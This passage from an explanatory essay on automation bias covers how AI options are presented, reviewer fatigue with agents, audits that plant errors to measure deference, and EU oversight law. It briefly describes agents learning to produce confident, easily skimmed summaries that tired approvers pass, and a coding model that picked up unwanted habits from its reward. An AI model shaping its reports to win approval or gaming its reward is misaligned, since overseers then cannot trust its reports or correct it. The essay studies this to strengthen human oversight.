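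Arguing for each of three options might make an AI look more competent than arguing for only one. Three arguments would also take longer to read, and a fluent argument for a bad option could persuade someone who would otherwise have dismissed it. If a doctor's list contains one likely diagnosis and two far-fetched ones, giving each an equally polished paragraph makes the choice look closer than it is.

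*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes having the AI explain alternatives only when its confidence is low. This saves reading time on easy cases. But it depends on how well calibrated the AI is, because when the AI is confidently wrong, the person gets an argument for the wrong answer and none for the right one.

### Hiding or shuffling the ranking

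Hiding the AI's ranking of the options stops people from deferring to it, but anyone who is a worse judge than the AI would have chosen better by following it.

People may also still take the first option after the list is shuffled, as Copilot Arena's users mostly did. Suppose each list has three options, one of them right, and the AI's favourite is right 80% of the time. Someone who always takes the first option will be right 80% of the time if the AI's favourite is listed first, but only a third of the time if the order is random.

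A tool could get some of both benefits by hiding the ranking until the person has chosen, then revealing it and allowing a change. This is another way to have people decide first, and choosing from a list takes less work than producing an answer. But the AI still wrote all the options. In the study of raters checking AI outputs, people couldn't see the ranking and still usually missed the right candidate when the AI's top one was wrong.

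### An easy way to say no

Rejecting a whole list should be as easy as accepting an option. If "none of these" is a small link that leads to an empty page, people have a good reason to settle for a mediocre draft. In a milder case, Beck and colleagues found that people who had to type in a replacement accepted more wrong figures.

But a button alone may not do much. In the film experiments, people could always answer "I don't know", but few did once an AI answer was on the screen, even when wrong answers cost them money.

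The step after someone rejects the AI's options probably matters more. A customer service worker who rejects three drafts could get a new one from a different model, or pass the question to a colleague, instead of writing a reply from scratch. In the experiment with noisy images, people who could leave the AI's list often did so when the right answer was on it. A second opinion would also limit this problem by giving them a chance to return to that answer.

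To test a button for rejecting every option, a company could show people some lists with no good option and some with one, then count how often they reject each kind. If the button raises both rejection rates equally, people are rejecting more lists but are no better at telling which ones to reject.

### Worn down by approving

All of these remedies assume that people can judge the options if they try. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people gradually lose this ability by working with AI agents.

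An agent can produce plans, file changes and reports of its own actions faster than anyone can read them, and it may repeatedly ask for permission to continue. People get tired of this and approve without looking closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" that a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

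If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when training its next agent, tired people's approvals will reinforce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next agent will then produce more of these, which makes careful review even less likely.

The evidence for the steps in this position paper's argument is uneven. Research on other kinds of automation supports the claim that people lose skills fairly well, but much of the evidence on AI agents comes from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and it is plausible because Cursor's Composer learned habits from its reward that its developers didn't want, though Cursor noticed and corrected them.

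They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search user only evaluates a page, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a changing plan. This difference doesn't rule out adaptation. The German students in 2016 relied less on Google's order than the students in earlier experiments, although their tasks and training may partly explain this.

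The remedies also conflict somewhat with this argument, because someone who approves fifty actions a day is already tired, and having to write down a first opinion and answer a question each time would make them more tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend many forms of friction, but also ways to save people's attention for decisions that need it. For example, a tool can automatically check whatever doesn't require judgment and present related changes together. They also recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't personally benefit from approving the output.

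### Auditing deference

An organisation can find out how much its staff defer to the AI by running small experiments during ordinary work. Asking staff whether they trust the AI isn't enough because, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, overreliance is a behaviour that doesn't follow directly from how much trust people feel.

Suppose an insurance company's staff answer customers' questions by choosing from AI-written drafts, one of which the AI recommends. The company could run three checks:

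- **Planted errors.** It takes 200 old questions with known answers and, for each, makes a list with one wrong draft and one right one. It marks the wrong draft as recommended in a random half of the lists and marks nothing in the others.
- **Random order.** It finds 400 questions with two acceptable drafts and lets a coin flip decide which comes first.
- **Blind repeats.** It shows staff 200 questions they answered weeks ago, without telling them. In a random half, it now recommends a draft they didn't choose. In the others, nothing has changed.

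| Check | Result | Estimated effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Staff chose the wrong draft 60 times out of 100 with the recommendation and 35 without | 25 points | ±13 points |
| Random order | Staff chose the first draft 248 times out of 400 | 24 points | ±10 points |
| Blind repeats | Staff changed their answer 30 times out of 100 with the new recommendation and 12 without | 18 points | ±11 points |

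The margin for the planted errors is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.134

The overreliance rate is 60%, but the recommendation accounts for only about 25 points of that (plausibly 12 to 38). Staff would have made the other mistakes without the recommendation, so a new interface won't fix them, and the company needs better training or better drafts instead.

The second check measures the effect of position, the difference between 62% when a draft comes first and 38% when it comes second. The third check needs unchanged repeats because, without them, the company would blame the AI for all 30 changes, even though people changed their minds 12 times for no apparent reason.

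These margins hold only if every choice is independent. In the first check, each half might instead be handled by a different group of ten people, with ten lists per person. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, the margin would grow from about 13 points to 18. Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. If staff catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

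The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Beck's participants caught most misspelt figures but missed most figures that broke the rules about what to count, so a company could get almost any result by choosing which errors to plant. The test should also include lists where the recommended draft is right. Otherwise, staff could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation.

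Planted errors must never reach a customer, and a hospital should use old or simulated cases. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planting errors, warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge individuals. Staff who fear being judged will look for the planted cases. Telling them that audits happen and reporting only group results should help.

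Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people override the AI. This takes less work because the data already exist, but a falling override rate could mean that staff are deferring more or that the AI has improved. If staff also catch fewer planted errors of the same difficulty, an improvement in the AI can't be the whole explanation.

### What European law requires

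Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to overreliance, and interpret, override or disregard the system's outputs.

A diagnostic tool that forces a doctor to choose from its own list would be hard to reconcile with the last requirement, the right to disregard the tool, even though strict lists made people more accurate in the image experiment.

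A guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, says that facilities must appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. To counter automation bias, it recommends dashboards that explain the AI's outputs, along with established procedures for overriding them. The procedures sound useful, but the dashboards seem less likely to help, because explanations alone have done little to reduce overreliance.

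Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people much. The students in Skitka's study followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite knowing that it could fail. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight rules barely address whether overseers can realistically comply with them. An audit with planted errors would give a regulator some evidence on that, and more than a certificate showing that staff had taken a course on automation bias.

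### When deferring is right

Making people more independent can also make decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that adding a human reviewer introduces noise if an AI consistently outperforms doctors at a task. Doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and a remedy for automation bias that strengthens those impressions could encourage this.

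Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. Whether the review helps depends on how often the AI is right.

| AI's accuracy alone | Gained from corrections | Lost from mistaken changes | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | 84% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.5 points | 89.5% |
| 95% | 2 points | 4.75 points | 92.25% |

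The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but goes from helping to doing harm as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 2% of its right answers to be worth having. (The table counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who catches the fatal ones may be worth having at a lower average accuracy.)

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price for medical AI that depends less on overstretched clinicians. Developers would have to show that a system works with minimal supervision, and experts would then check random samples of its work. This could extend care to places with few specialists, and it wouldn't rely on tired people to notice errors one at a time.

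Deferring to an AI because it did well in testing relies on it staying that good. A doctor who defers to an AI because it is right 90% of the time loses that justification if its accuracy falls to 60%, and most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't report the decline even when asked. Checking 100 random cases against known answers would almost certainly reveal a fall that large.
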